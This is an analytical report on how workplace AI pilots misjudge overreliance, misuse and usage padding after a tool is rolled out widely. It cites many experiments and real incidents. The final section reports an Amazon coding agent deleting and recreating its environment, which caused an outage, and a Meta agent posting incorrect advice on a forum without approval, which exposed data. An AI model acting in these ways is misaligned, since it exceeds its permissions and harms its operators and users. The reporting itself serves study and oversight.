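Observation can also discourage people from using a tool that would help them. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories. Workers made a first choice, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then change their answer to match. A human resources specialist would score the workers, and the highest scorers had a better chance of another job at double the pay.

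Almog told a randomly chosen control group that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and told the other workers that the specialist would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer. The workers in this second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the control group, and their accuracy was 76.4%, against 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choices but got no more of them right, and they were no better at recognising when to follow the AI.

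This happened even though Almog had told everyone that the specialist would judge them only on their likely accuracy if they repeated the task with the same help. Telling workers that the specialist knew of their good record did not remove the effect. Further tests indicated that workers feared appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement. They had some reason to worry. When Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers, they marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. In a separate experiment, Almog (2025) found that people ignored useful AI advice for the sake of appearances even when no money depended on it.

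Office workers seem to have similar fears. In four experiments with 4,439 people, Jessica Reif of Duke University and her colleagues found that people who use AI at work expect others to judge them less competent and less motivated, and that others do judge them that way, according to the abstract on MindBlog (2025). In PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif said that industry surveys suggesting people hide their use of AI helped prompt the research.

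The effect in an office pilot depends on what staff think the evaluator wants. In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever they are more confident in it than in their own. Workers who also care how switching looks will be less accurate. If it looks bad, they will keep some answers that the AI would have improved, and if it looks good, they will drop some that were better than the AI's.

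Staff may use the tool for tasks it does badly if an evaluator counts how often they use it. A manager who thinks that good writers don't need help may make staff hold back from using it. Pilot participants have official permission to use the tool, which should reduce the stigma, so Almog's figures may overstate how much they hold back.

When staff hold back from using the tool, a pilot understates its benefit and can also hide failures. If staff accept fewer of the AI's answers without getting better at spotting wrong ones, they accept fewer wrong answers too. The pilot will then record less overreliance than will occur once people feel free to use the tool as they like.

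Misuse is even easier to hide, because staff usually know which uses would get them into trouble. For example, a recruiter might want the assistant to rank job applicants, which the employer forbids. During the pilot, the recruiter either doesn't try it or does it on a personal account at home, so the pilot's logs contain no misuse. Months later, when nobody seems to be reading the logs, the recruiter starts ranking applicants with the office tool. Low misuse in a closely watched pilot is therefore weak evidence that staff don't want to misuse the tool.

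Close observation can also offset the effect of choosing enthusiasts. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of Shaw and Nave's work, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. A pilot of closely observed, keen volunteers may therefore have a moderate error rate only because the two effects partly cancel out. Correcting for just one of them could make the estimate less accurate.

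### Novelty and learning

People try a new tool on some tasks only to see what happens, so early use is a poor guide to later habits. In the Department for Business and Trade pilot, daily use peaked in early October, near the start.

The bias is larger in short pilots. Suppose a tool saves 10 minutes a day in the long run, and enthusiasm adds another 10 minutes at the start, with this extra saving halving every month. The average saving would be about 14 minutes a day over a three-month pilot, but just under 12 in the third month. The trend within a pilot can therefore be more informative than its average, provided the same people supply the data throughout.

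Learning has the opposite effect to novelty. Someone who needs several weeks to find out which requests work will save less time in the pilot than later. This may be one reason the Fraunhofer scientists' ratings of Copilot rose. Novelty and learning can occur together, so a flat trend does not rule out either.

It is uncertain whether users check more or less carefully as they get used to a tool. New users may check carefully because they do not yet trust it, then relax after months of good results. Or they may trust it too much at first and become more careful after an embarrassing mistake. In *Adjust for Trust*, overreliance was 29.9% among people who used AI at least once a week and 28.9% among those who used it about once a month. The study compared different people at one time, so it cannot rule out that individuals become less careful with experience.

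### Training and support

Workers in the original Hawthorne studies also received support. Managers supervised them closely and made other changes during the research, so McCambridge and colleagues left reanalyses of the factory data out of their review. They also excluded any study that combined observation with help such as feedback. Their odds ratio of 1.17 therefore does not estimate the difference between a well-supported pilot and a poorly supported rollout.

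Support can have lasting benefits. The Taiwanese hospital ran its campaign for years, combining training and observation with feedback to staff, and the share of patients who caught infections there fell from 3.7% to 3.1%. Open observation overstated how often staff washed their hands, but the fall in infections was real.

A company can reproduce a pilot's support after rollout only if it is willing to pay for it. For the NHS, giving each person the same help as in the trial would take about seventeen times as many hours from trainers and advisers, unless some of the help could be automated. A business case that counts the trial's time savings but not these hours understates the cost of achieving those savings.

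In the Department for Work and Pensions trial, few of the interviewed users remembered any formal training, so informal help from colleagues who already liked the tool may have mattered more.

Help given to pilot participants can keep failures out of the results. In a hypothetical pilot, an assistant misreads dates in scanned letters, and a participant tells the project team. An adviser then tells everyone in the pilot's chat group to type the dates in by hand. The errors stop, the final survey records satisfied users, and the report to the board doesn't mention scanned letters. After rollout, thousands of people who never saw the advice start scanning letters and can get wrong dates.

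## Overreliance in the general workforce

A wrong date that an AI tool reads from a scanned letter does harm only if someone accepts it. Users can't report errors they didn't notice, so surveys miss them. Researchers therefore need to study known errors that users haven't been told about.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers can plant errors by writing a false answer themselves or instructing the AI to give one. This produces as many errors as the experiment needs, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Alternatively, they can let a real system answer questions with known solutions and pick out its mistakes afterwards.

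A good system makes few natural mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists worked with a model that was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120 (10%), a pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and became less accurate. With so few errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

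The result also depends on which wrong outputs researchers count. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians recorded their own answer, saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the published counts allow at least three measures of the harm from these errors.

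| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was right, AI was wrong, physician gave up the right answer | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Physician's final answer was wrong after wrong advice | 61 of 92 | 66% |
| Right answers lost to wrong advice, among all decisions | 17 of 736 | 2% |

Researchers often prefer the first measure because it counts only cases where wrong advice could change a right answer to a wrong one. The second includes 44 cases in which the physician was wrong from the start, so the AI may have changed nothing. The physicians accepted between 18% (17 of 92) and 66% of the wrong outputs, depending on how many of those 44 cases ended with the AI's wrong answer.

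The third measure sounds the most reassuring, mostly because the AI was rarely wrong. For example, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, or about 7%. The 560 include every case where the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice they received.

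The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. An office worker who asks the assistant about a notice period usually has no answer of their own to stick to, so experiments like this one probably understate overreliance in offices.

Overreliance should also be measured alongside the share of correct advice that people follow, because someone who ignores the tool completely has an overreliance of zero but gets no benefit from it. The table compares the two shares in two sets of experiments. The first row comes from Shaw and Nave's reasoning puzzles, as reported in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. The other rows come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which the AI was right 75% of the time and the researchers varied how they displayed its advice.

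| Experiment | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, 359 people | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, one display | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, another display | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

People accepted wrong advice about 8 points more often with the second display than with the first, but they were no worse at telling good advice from bad. They followed more of both. An evaluator who saw only the 8-point rise might conclude that the second display made users careless. Money and immediate feedback improved people's judgement in Shaw and Nave's later experiment, where the gap was about 35 points for the paid group and 8 points for the others.

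Finally, a high rate of overreliance doesn't always mean a lot of harm:

errors accepted = number of outputs × share that are wrong × overreliance

If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and users accept 30% of its errors, 30 errors get through in 1,000 outputs. If a more accurate tool is wrong 2% of the time and users accept 80% of its errors, only 16 get through. An organisation should prefer the second tool unless its accepted errors are much more serious.

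### Why it may grow after a pilot

As errors become rarer, catching each one takes more checking. Suppose that checking an output takes three minutes and catches three-quarters of errors. If a tool is wrong once in ten outputs, a user spends an average of 40 minutes checking for each error caught. If it is wrong once in a hundred, the user spends 400 minutes, nearly a full working day. Most people would stop checking long before then, and for many outputs that would be the right choice.

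Psychologists described overreliance in aircraft pilots and other operators of automated equipment long before chatbots existed. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises it, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributed both complacency and the uncritical acceptance of automated advice to how people divide their limited attention. Busy people attend to whatever seems most likely to go wrong, so they pay less attention to a tool that has worked for months.

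Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested for overreliance among 181 professional recruiters who screened CVs with the help of an algorithm. Recruiters given a more accurate algorithm spent less effort on the CVs and judged the applicants less accurately than those given a less accurate one.

A tool's early success can have the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, and most of the radiologists then made errors they would not have made alone. A pilot that starts with easy tasks could unintentionally build trust in the same way.

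Other evidence suggests that people trust AI without waiting for it to establish a good record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people reasoning questions and let them discuss five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the experiments with feedback, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

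| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Persuaded, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row is not statistically reliable, so people without feedback treated the two assistants alike. Reliance was high in the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A good record did not increase it much. Jones and colleagues told the chatbot to argue for a particular answer and picked questions that people find hard, so an office assistant would probably mislead people less often.

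These results suggest a different explanation for growing overreliance. Users may trust the tool from the start, and a pilot may keep that trust in check by giving them feedback that they lose after the rollout. They then mostly learn of a mistake when it causes trouble, often months later and in another department.

AI advice can also make people more confident, which gives them less reason to check their answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that confidence rose in film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, where the AI was usually wrong.

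### Education and copying

Pilot volunteers tend to have more education than other staff, so it would help to know whether education protects people from AI errors. The largest recent experiment on education, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), answers a related question. Its participants were 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. The low-education group consisted of 520 people who had completed less than half of a degree or other post-school course, and the rest had completed more than half.

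Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, with a short report containing text, a figure and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and already had the report. Participants earned more money for better answers.

The chatbot narrowed the high-education group's lead in scores over the low-education group from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations. As with the customer-support agents, AI helped the weaker group more, so a pilot of well-educated volunteers might understate the benefit of a rollout.

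The chat logs show that 64% of final answers from people who used the chatbot contained a full copy of its text. The low-education group was 10 percentage points more likely to copy in full, while the high-education group more often mixed the AI's words with their own. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) call submitting unmodified output "passive pasting" and suggest that it may explain some of the gains in other experiments.

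Copying a good answer is sensible, and the experiment had no planted errors, so it can't show who would have accepted a bad one. As a rough estimate, the two groups' overreliance would differ by 10 points if full copying let every error through and any editing caught every error. But editing surely misses some errors, and the groups may differ in how many they miss.

Cruces and colleagues also divided participants in the AI group, including those who didn't use the chatbot, by how much help they asked for and how long they spent on the task. Those who asked for a lot of help but spent little time were the most likely to let an error pass. They made up 21% of the low-education participants with AI access and 24% of the high-education ones, so on this measure education did not distinguish careful people from careless ones.

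About 35% of the people who started the experiment did not finish it, and everyone needed a personal computer to take part. The participants may therefore have been more comfortable with computers than the general workforce. The study also took place outside any employer's offices.

### Professional skill

There is stronger evidence that skill in the work itself protects people from overreliance. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, experience helped, but only the most experienced readers kept much of their accuracy.

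| Radiologists | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate without bad advice, so an employer who had tested their ordinary work would not have predicted that bad advice would lower accuracy by 60 points for some and 37 for others. The 30% error rate after the first ten cases was much higher than in a usable product, so the size of these drops doesn't transfer to practice.

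*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that other studies found effects in the same direction. Junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong output more often, and people deferred more when the output was hard to verify.

Expertise did not prevent overreliance. Most physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had at least four years' experience after specialist training, yet overall the physicians abandoned 35% of their right answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them. They did so in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they judged that none did.

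Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, which could explain part of that difference. But the result still makes it hard to rely on citations as a safeguard. Many AI office assistants now attach sources to their answers, and staff who glance at a plausible source may feel that they have checked the answer.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, far more than most office pilots offer. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, but for one randomly chosen group the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors in its suggestions. About 70% of both groups consulted it, and the group shown the errors scored significantly lower, according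 to NEJM Clinician. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those with AI did better on tasks within its abilities. On one task that the researchers chose because the AI would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

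Results from real clinics are sometimes less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared material for specialists before they saw a patient. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors with and without this material, and they took this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not copying it. The evidence is weaker than that, because if the chatbot was usually right, doctors who relied on it heavily would write much the same notes as doctors who ignored it. The trial makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it did not test what the doctors would do with a wrong assessment.

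### Time pressure and temperament

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts overturned correct judgements about 7% of the time whether or not they were under time pressure, although short deadlines might be expected to increase overreliance by leaving less time for checking. Their mistakes were larger when time was short. These results are only descriptive, because the study had too few usable cases for statistical tests.

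Shaw and Nave gave 485 members of the general public reasoning puzzles and a chatbot, and limited half of them to 30 seconds per puzzle, according to PsyPost. Time pressure affected overall performance, but wrong AI answers reduced accuracy with or without it. Workload may therefore explain less of the careless acceptance of AI output in busy offices than managers might assume.

Personal traits, including trust in AI, mattered more in these experiments. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, rejected wrong answers more often, as did people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Jones and colleagues also found that people high in need for cognition were best at resisting the chatbot.

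### Whether volunteers overrely more or less

Volunteers for an AI pilot are likely to be unusual in several of these ways at once, and the effects pull in opposite directions. It helps to split overreliance in two. If a user who doesn't check an output accepts it, and a user who notices an error rejects it, then:

overreliance = 1 − (share of outputs checked × share of errors that a check catches)

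Trust in AI mainly affects how many outputs people check, while skill mainly affects how many errors they catch in those outputs. In a hypothetical organisation, keen volunteers check half of the outputs and catch 80% of the errors in them. Their colleagues trust AI less and check 70%, but they know less about the subject and catch only half of the errors in the outputs they check.

| | Volunteers | Other staff |
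|---|---|---|
| Task that needs expertise to check | 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 60% | 1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 65% |
| Task that anyone can check | 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 60% | 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44% |

The volunteers overrely slightly less than the general workforce on the first task and considerably more on the second, even though their habits don't change. A pilot would therefore underestimate the workforce's overreliance on the first task and overestimate it on the second.

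The evidence from the radiologists, the junior trainees and the copying in Argentina gives some support to the view that volunteers are safer. People who often work on documents may apply for a licence for that reason, and they may also be good at spotting errors in documents. The invented organisation, where 2.4% of errors got through in the pilot and 5.4% in the workforce, is based on this assumption.

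*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show whether the confidence or the difference in critical thinking came first. But its findings agree with Shaw and Nave's experiments, which measured behaviour.

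It therefore matters whether a pilot selects for enthusiasm or expertise. At the Department for Work and Pensions, licence holders stood out mainly for their interest in AI, so the selection seems to have been more for enthusiasm. If that pattern is common, volunteers in office pilots could easily be less careful than their colleagues on ordinary tasks, such as checking a date against a letter. On specialised tasks, such as judging whether a summary of a legal dispute is fair, the rest of the workforce is more likely to do worse.

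This is a guess from indirect evidence. A direct test would show the same wrong outputs to volunteers and to randomly selected staff. The Department for Business and Trade included both groups in its pilot but did not plant errors in the outputs.

Volunteers also use the assistant more, which further complicates the comparison. A reluctant employee who opens it once a month will accept few of its errors, however readily they trust it. The risk is greater with an employee who did not want the tool and doesn't know its weaknesses, but begins to use it every day because it is available and a deadline is close.

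### Losing the skill to notice

People who rely on AI for long enough may lose the skill they need to catch its errors, or never acquire it. In the invented organisation, if volunteers' checks caught 60% of errors instead of 80%, their overreliance would rise from 60% to 70% even if they checked as often as before.

Cruces and colleagues tested whether this effect appears immediately. After the main task, they took the chatbot away and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the business problem and answer two questions about the material. People who had used AI did no worse than those who had not, and in the low-education group they did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations. The researchers cite other experiments, by Bastani, by Shen and Tamkin, and by Liu, in which people who had let AI do the thinking did worse once they had to work alone.

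The averages hide a large difference among people who asked the AI for a lot of help. Those who spent little time on the task wrote answers as good as those of people who spent longer, but in the follow-up without AI they scored only 0.065 standard deviations above people who had neither asked for much help nor spent much time. Those who spent longer scored 0.732 above that same group. Because the answers were equally good, a manager could not have told from them which employees understood what they had sent.

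Cruces and colleagues asked their follow-up questions within minutes, so their experiment measures what people took in, not whether they lost a skill over time. A three-month office pilot has nearly the same limitation, because its participants learned their jobs before the tool arrived and their skills are unlikely to fade noticeably by the final survey. Someone who joins after the rollout may never draft a briefing without help, and even a pilot that perfectly represented current staff would not include anyone like them.

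### Fabricated sources in published reports

The best-documented case of professional overreliance involves the consulting firm Deloitte. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the firm to review the computer system behind its rules for jobseekers on benefits. After the final report appeared in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment, as Newsday (2025) reported.

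Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that it had considered the business case for using AI tools to analyse computer code, one part of the work, and agreed to it. They show that Deloitte told Australia's finance department it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had apologised to it for badly transcribed references without mentioning AI.

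Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department asked for the last instalment, A$97,587, of a fee that Newsday put at A$440,000. Deloitte said the corrections left its findings and recommendations unchanged, but its chief executive wrote in an October 2025 letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

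The facts about PwC are less settled. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, examined four reports that PwC's Middle East firm published between 2024 and 2026 and found errors. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times verified the errors. One web address in the footnotes contained a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. A report on electric vehicles put the number of public charging points in China at 13 million, but the source it cited put the number at 3.58 million.

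GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* classes only four citations across the reports as clearly fake. Many more were real sources that did not support the claims they were cited for, and GPTZero acknowledges that some of the mistakes were human. According to International Accounting Bulletin, PwC Middle East said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources* noted that the firm had not explained how the errors got in. Staff probably passed on unchecked AI output, but unlike Deloitte, PwC has not confirmed this.

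Similar cases have followed quickly in 2026. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge in April for AI-generated errors in a court filing, and EY withdrew a study of loyalty programmes in May, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. KPMG withdrew its report in June. In November, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) described accusations involving up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

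None of these cases is known to be a failure that a pilot hid, because the firms have not published pilots of the tools involved. Deloitte had a policy and a review process, but people did not follow them, and a better pilot might not have changed that.

The Deloitte case resembles task selection in pilots in one respect. The department had assessed AI for analysing code and agreed that the tools were worth using for that, but the errors came from summaries and references, which the assessment did not cover. Whoever completed the citations may have trusted the tool more because a client had approved it for something else, though nothing in the letters shows this.

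Publicised incidents are also a selected sample. False references in public reports are unusually easy to catch because any reader can look them up, and GPTZero searches for likely ones automatically. Rudge could find the errors in Deloitte's report because the department had put it on its website. Nobody outside a company can check a figure such as the notice period in an internal briefing, so known incidents include many invented references and hardly any wrong figures, whichever is more common at work.

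## Misuse when everyone has access

Staff can accept a wrong answer without breaking any rule. Misuse has other causes, such as not knowing the rules, handling data the tool should not receive, and being ordered to use the tool. These causes can become more common when a tool is extended from volunteers to the whole workforce.

An organisation can make training a condition of joining a pilot. After rollout the tool is simply there, and people who skipped the training can use it anyway. They may know as little about its security risks as the non-participants in the Department for Business and Trade's focus group did. Rollout also brings in more kinds of data. A pilot in a head office deals mostly with policy papers and meeting notes, while staff in a benefits office work with claimants' bank details and medical reports. The two changes multiply:

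share of users at risk of entering confidential data = share who handle such data × share of those who don't know the rule

Suppose 30% of the participants in a pilot handle confidential data, and 20% of those don't know the rule for handling it. Then 6% of participants are at risk of misusing the data. If the figures after rollout are 60% and 50%, the share at risk is 30%, five times as high.

An assistant such as Copilot searches the files its user has permission to open, and permissions are often wider than anyone intended. For example, someone in human resources may have saved a salary list in a folder open to the whole company, where nobody found it. After the rollout, an employee who asks the assistant what a colleague earns may get an answer from that list. The pilot's participants had the same access, but none of them happened to ask. With AI agents, which can take actions such as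 changing settings or posting messages, excessive permissions can lead to damage as well as disclosure.

### What staff admit to

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The survey ran online from November 2024 to January 2025, with about 1,000 people per country, matched to the national population by age, gender and region. Of the respondents, 32,352 were in work. Those who used AI at work answered questions beginning "At your work, how often have you…", on a scale from never to very often.

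| What they had done at work | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Uploaded company information to a public AI tool | 48% |
| Used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate | 47% |
| Used AI tools without knowing whether this was allowed | 56% |
| Hidden their use of AI, or presented its output as their own | 57% |
| Seen or heard of other people using AI inappropriately | 63% |

These shares include people who answered "rarely". For example, 34% had uploaded company information at least sometimes and 14% had done so rarely. The researchers describe this as sensitive information, such as financial, sales or customer data, but they labeled the chart item only "company information", which could include a published brochure. Nearly a quarter of the working respondents were self-employed or owned a business, and many of them presumably set their own rules.

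Knowledge of the rules was poor. Only two in five respondents said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five did not know whether it had one. Most of the use was also outside the employer's control, as 70% of AI users used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided.

Gillespie and colleagues warn that the survey may understate improper use, because people dislike admitting it even anonymously. People also cannot report breaking a rule they have never heard of. Asking about colleagues does not solve the problem, since a whole team may report the same careless member. The survey also does not measure severity, because it counts uploading a customer database the same as uploading an agenda. A survey of pilot participants would probably understate misuse even more, since the employer usually runs it and respondents may want to keep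 their licences.

Of the AI users whose employer had banned generative AI, 67% had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public tools, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but employees who obey a ban are mostly missing from these percentages, which cover only people who use AI at work.

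In a hypothetical company of 100 people with no AI policy, 60 use AI and 20 of them upload company information, or 33% of users. In another company of 100, a ban has cut the number of users to 30, and 20 of them upload company information, or 67% of users. In both companies, 20% of all staff upload. If the ban had instead left 15 users, 10 of whom uploaded, it would have halved the number of uploaders, but a survey of AI users would still show 67%. Employers with more sensitive data or a past leak may also be more likely to ban AI.

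### Usage targets

Some employers require staff to use an AI tool. A voluntary pilot cannot show how people respond to this requirement, because volunteers have no quota to meet.

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company in China. In March 2025 the company gave roughly 5,000 office, sales and technical staff an internal assistant that could search company documents. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target got a formal warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it again.

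By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. The requirement covered every branch from the same day, so nobody can tell how many would have tried it anyway, but the jump was sharp. The researchers could also read every query, and they counted one as low quality if it exactly repeated a query the same person had sent that month, or if an AI model classified it as personal or unrelated to work. The model's classifications agreed closely with those of human judges on a sample of 1,000 queries. In July headquarters lowered the target to 100, so the two targets can be compared.

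| Among staff who used the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent exactly the required number | 12% | 11% |
| Exceeded the target by more than a tenth | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were low quality | 31% | 18% |

Under the higher target, each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few workdays accounted for 7% to 8%. Staff were evidently catching up before the deadline. The 31% figure is probably too low, because a reworded repeat or a pointless question about a work topic would have passed as genuine.

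Headquarters lowered the target because staff complained about the time it took to meet, without looking at their queries. Some branches applied the change at once, others waited for confirmation, and 15 of the 42 kept the old target until the end of the year. By comparing branches, Gong and colleagues estimated that the lower target cut use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, of which 26.0 were repeated or off-task. The fall in other queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff whose results the researchers could see. This result is less certain than the finding about repeated and off-task queries because those staff worked in only eight branches, but it held up when the researchers left out any one branch.

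The employees who had tried the assistant before the quota began are the closest equivalent to pilot volunteers. They too sent fewer queries, and fewer low-quality ones, after the quota fell. The quota had apparently made even willing users pad their numbers, so to reveal the problem in a pilot, the company would have had to impose a quota on some participants, not just choose them more carefully. Likewise, a company that introduces a quota with its rollout cannot treat a rise in use since the pilot as a sign that staff find the tool more useful.

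American technology companies have had a similar problem with tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and generate. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. Staff described colleagues running unnecessary tasks through MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building AI agents, to raise their totals.

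An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that a group of employees had created one such leaderboard, KiroRank, as an informal tracker, and that the company had since retired it (*Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee 'Tokenmaxxing'*, 2026). An employee also built Meta's leaderboard, which ranked the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 staff and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" (Fortune, 2026). Pressure to use AI can therefore come from colleagues as well as management. In *The Pulse*, Gergely describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce inflating their usage in the same way.

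These accounts show that padding happened, but not how common it was. The Chinese study is better evidence of how widespread it was, though the staff it covered faced fines, while the Americans mostly faced rankings and expectations.

By June 2026 some employers had reversed course. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use of AI because of the cost. A cap could cause a different kind of misuse, since an employee who reaches it before finishing a task can continue in a personal account.

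### Incidents after wide release

Padding wastes money when the tool only writes text, but it is more dangerous with a tool like MeshClaw, whose agents can trigger code releases. None of the reports links a serious incident to padding, but several incidents show what can happen when a tool has broad permissions or staff use one without approval.

A temporary employee of the NSW Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT between 12 and 15 March 2025, according to the agency's public register. The spreadsheet held personal information about people who had applied to a housing programme. The agency stated in *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* that it had not authorised the tool. In October it confirmed that the upload had affected 2,031 people, according to Times News Group's *NSW authority's AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* (2025).

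A trial of an approved assistant would not have caught this, because the data went to a different tool. Temporary staff are also unlikely to get pilot licences, and a three-month trial that began in March would have ended before the agency confirmed the scale of the breach. A survey of the tools all staff were already using, including staff on short contracts, would have been more likely to reveal the risk.

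In January 2026, Microsoft identified a fault in Copilot Chat, the chatbot within its office programs. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the chatbot was summarising emails that users had labelled confidential, although their employers had set rules to prevent it. The emails were in the users' own Drafts and Sent folders. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* records Microsoft's statement that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. TahawulTech reported that a notice about the fault appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England, and that the NHS said the fault had not exposed any patient information.

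This was a product fault, so no employee had misused anything. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in its notice. If the faulty code arrived after an organisation's trial had ended, the trial could not have revealed it. Even if the fault had been present, participants might not have noticed, because a summary of emails they had written themselves would have looked normal. To detect the fault, someone would have had to label an email confidential, ask Copilot about it and know that Copilot should refuse.

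Amazon's case is the most disputed. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025, and that the agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon said the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have led to the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the event affected a single cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions.

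The two sides disagree more about blame than about events. According to Engadget, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". A trial among engineers with the correct permissions would therefore have shown the safeguard working. It would have exposed the weakness only if someone with the wrong permissions had attempted a destructive change. A review of permissions would have found the weakness more reliably. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

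An agent at Meta harmed people who were not using it. In March 2026 an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without approval, The Information reported. An employee followed the incorrect advice, which exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised staff for nearly two hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

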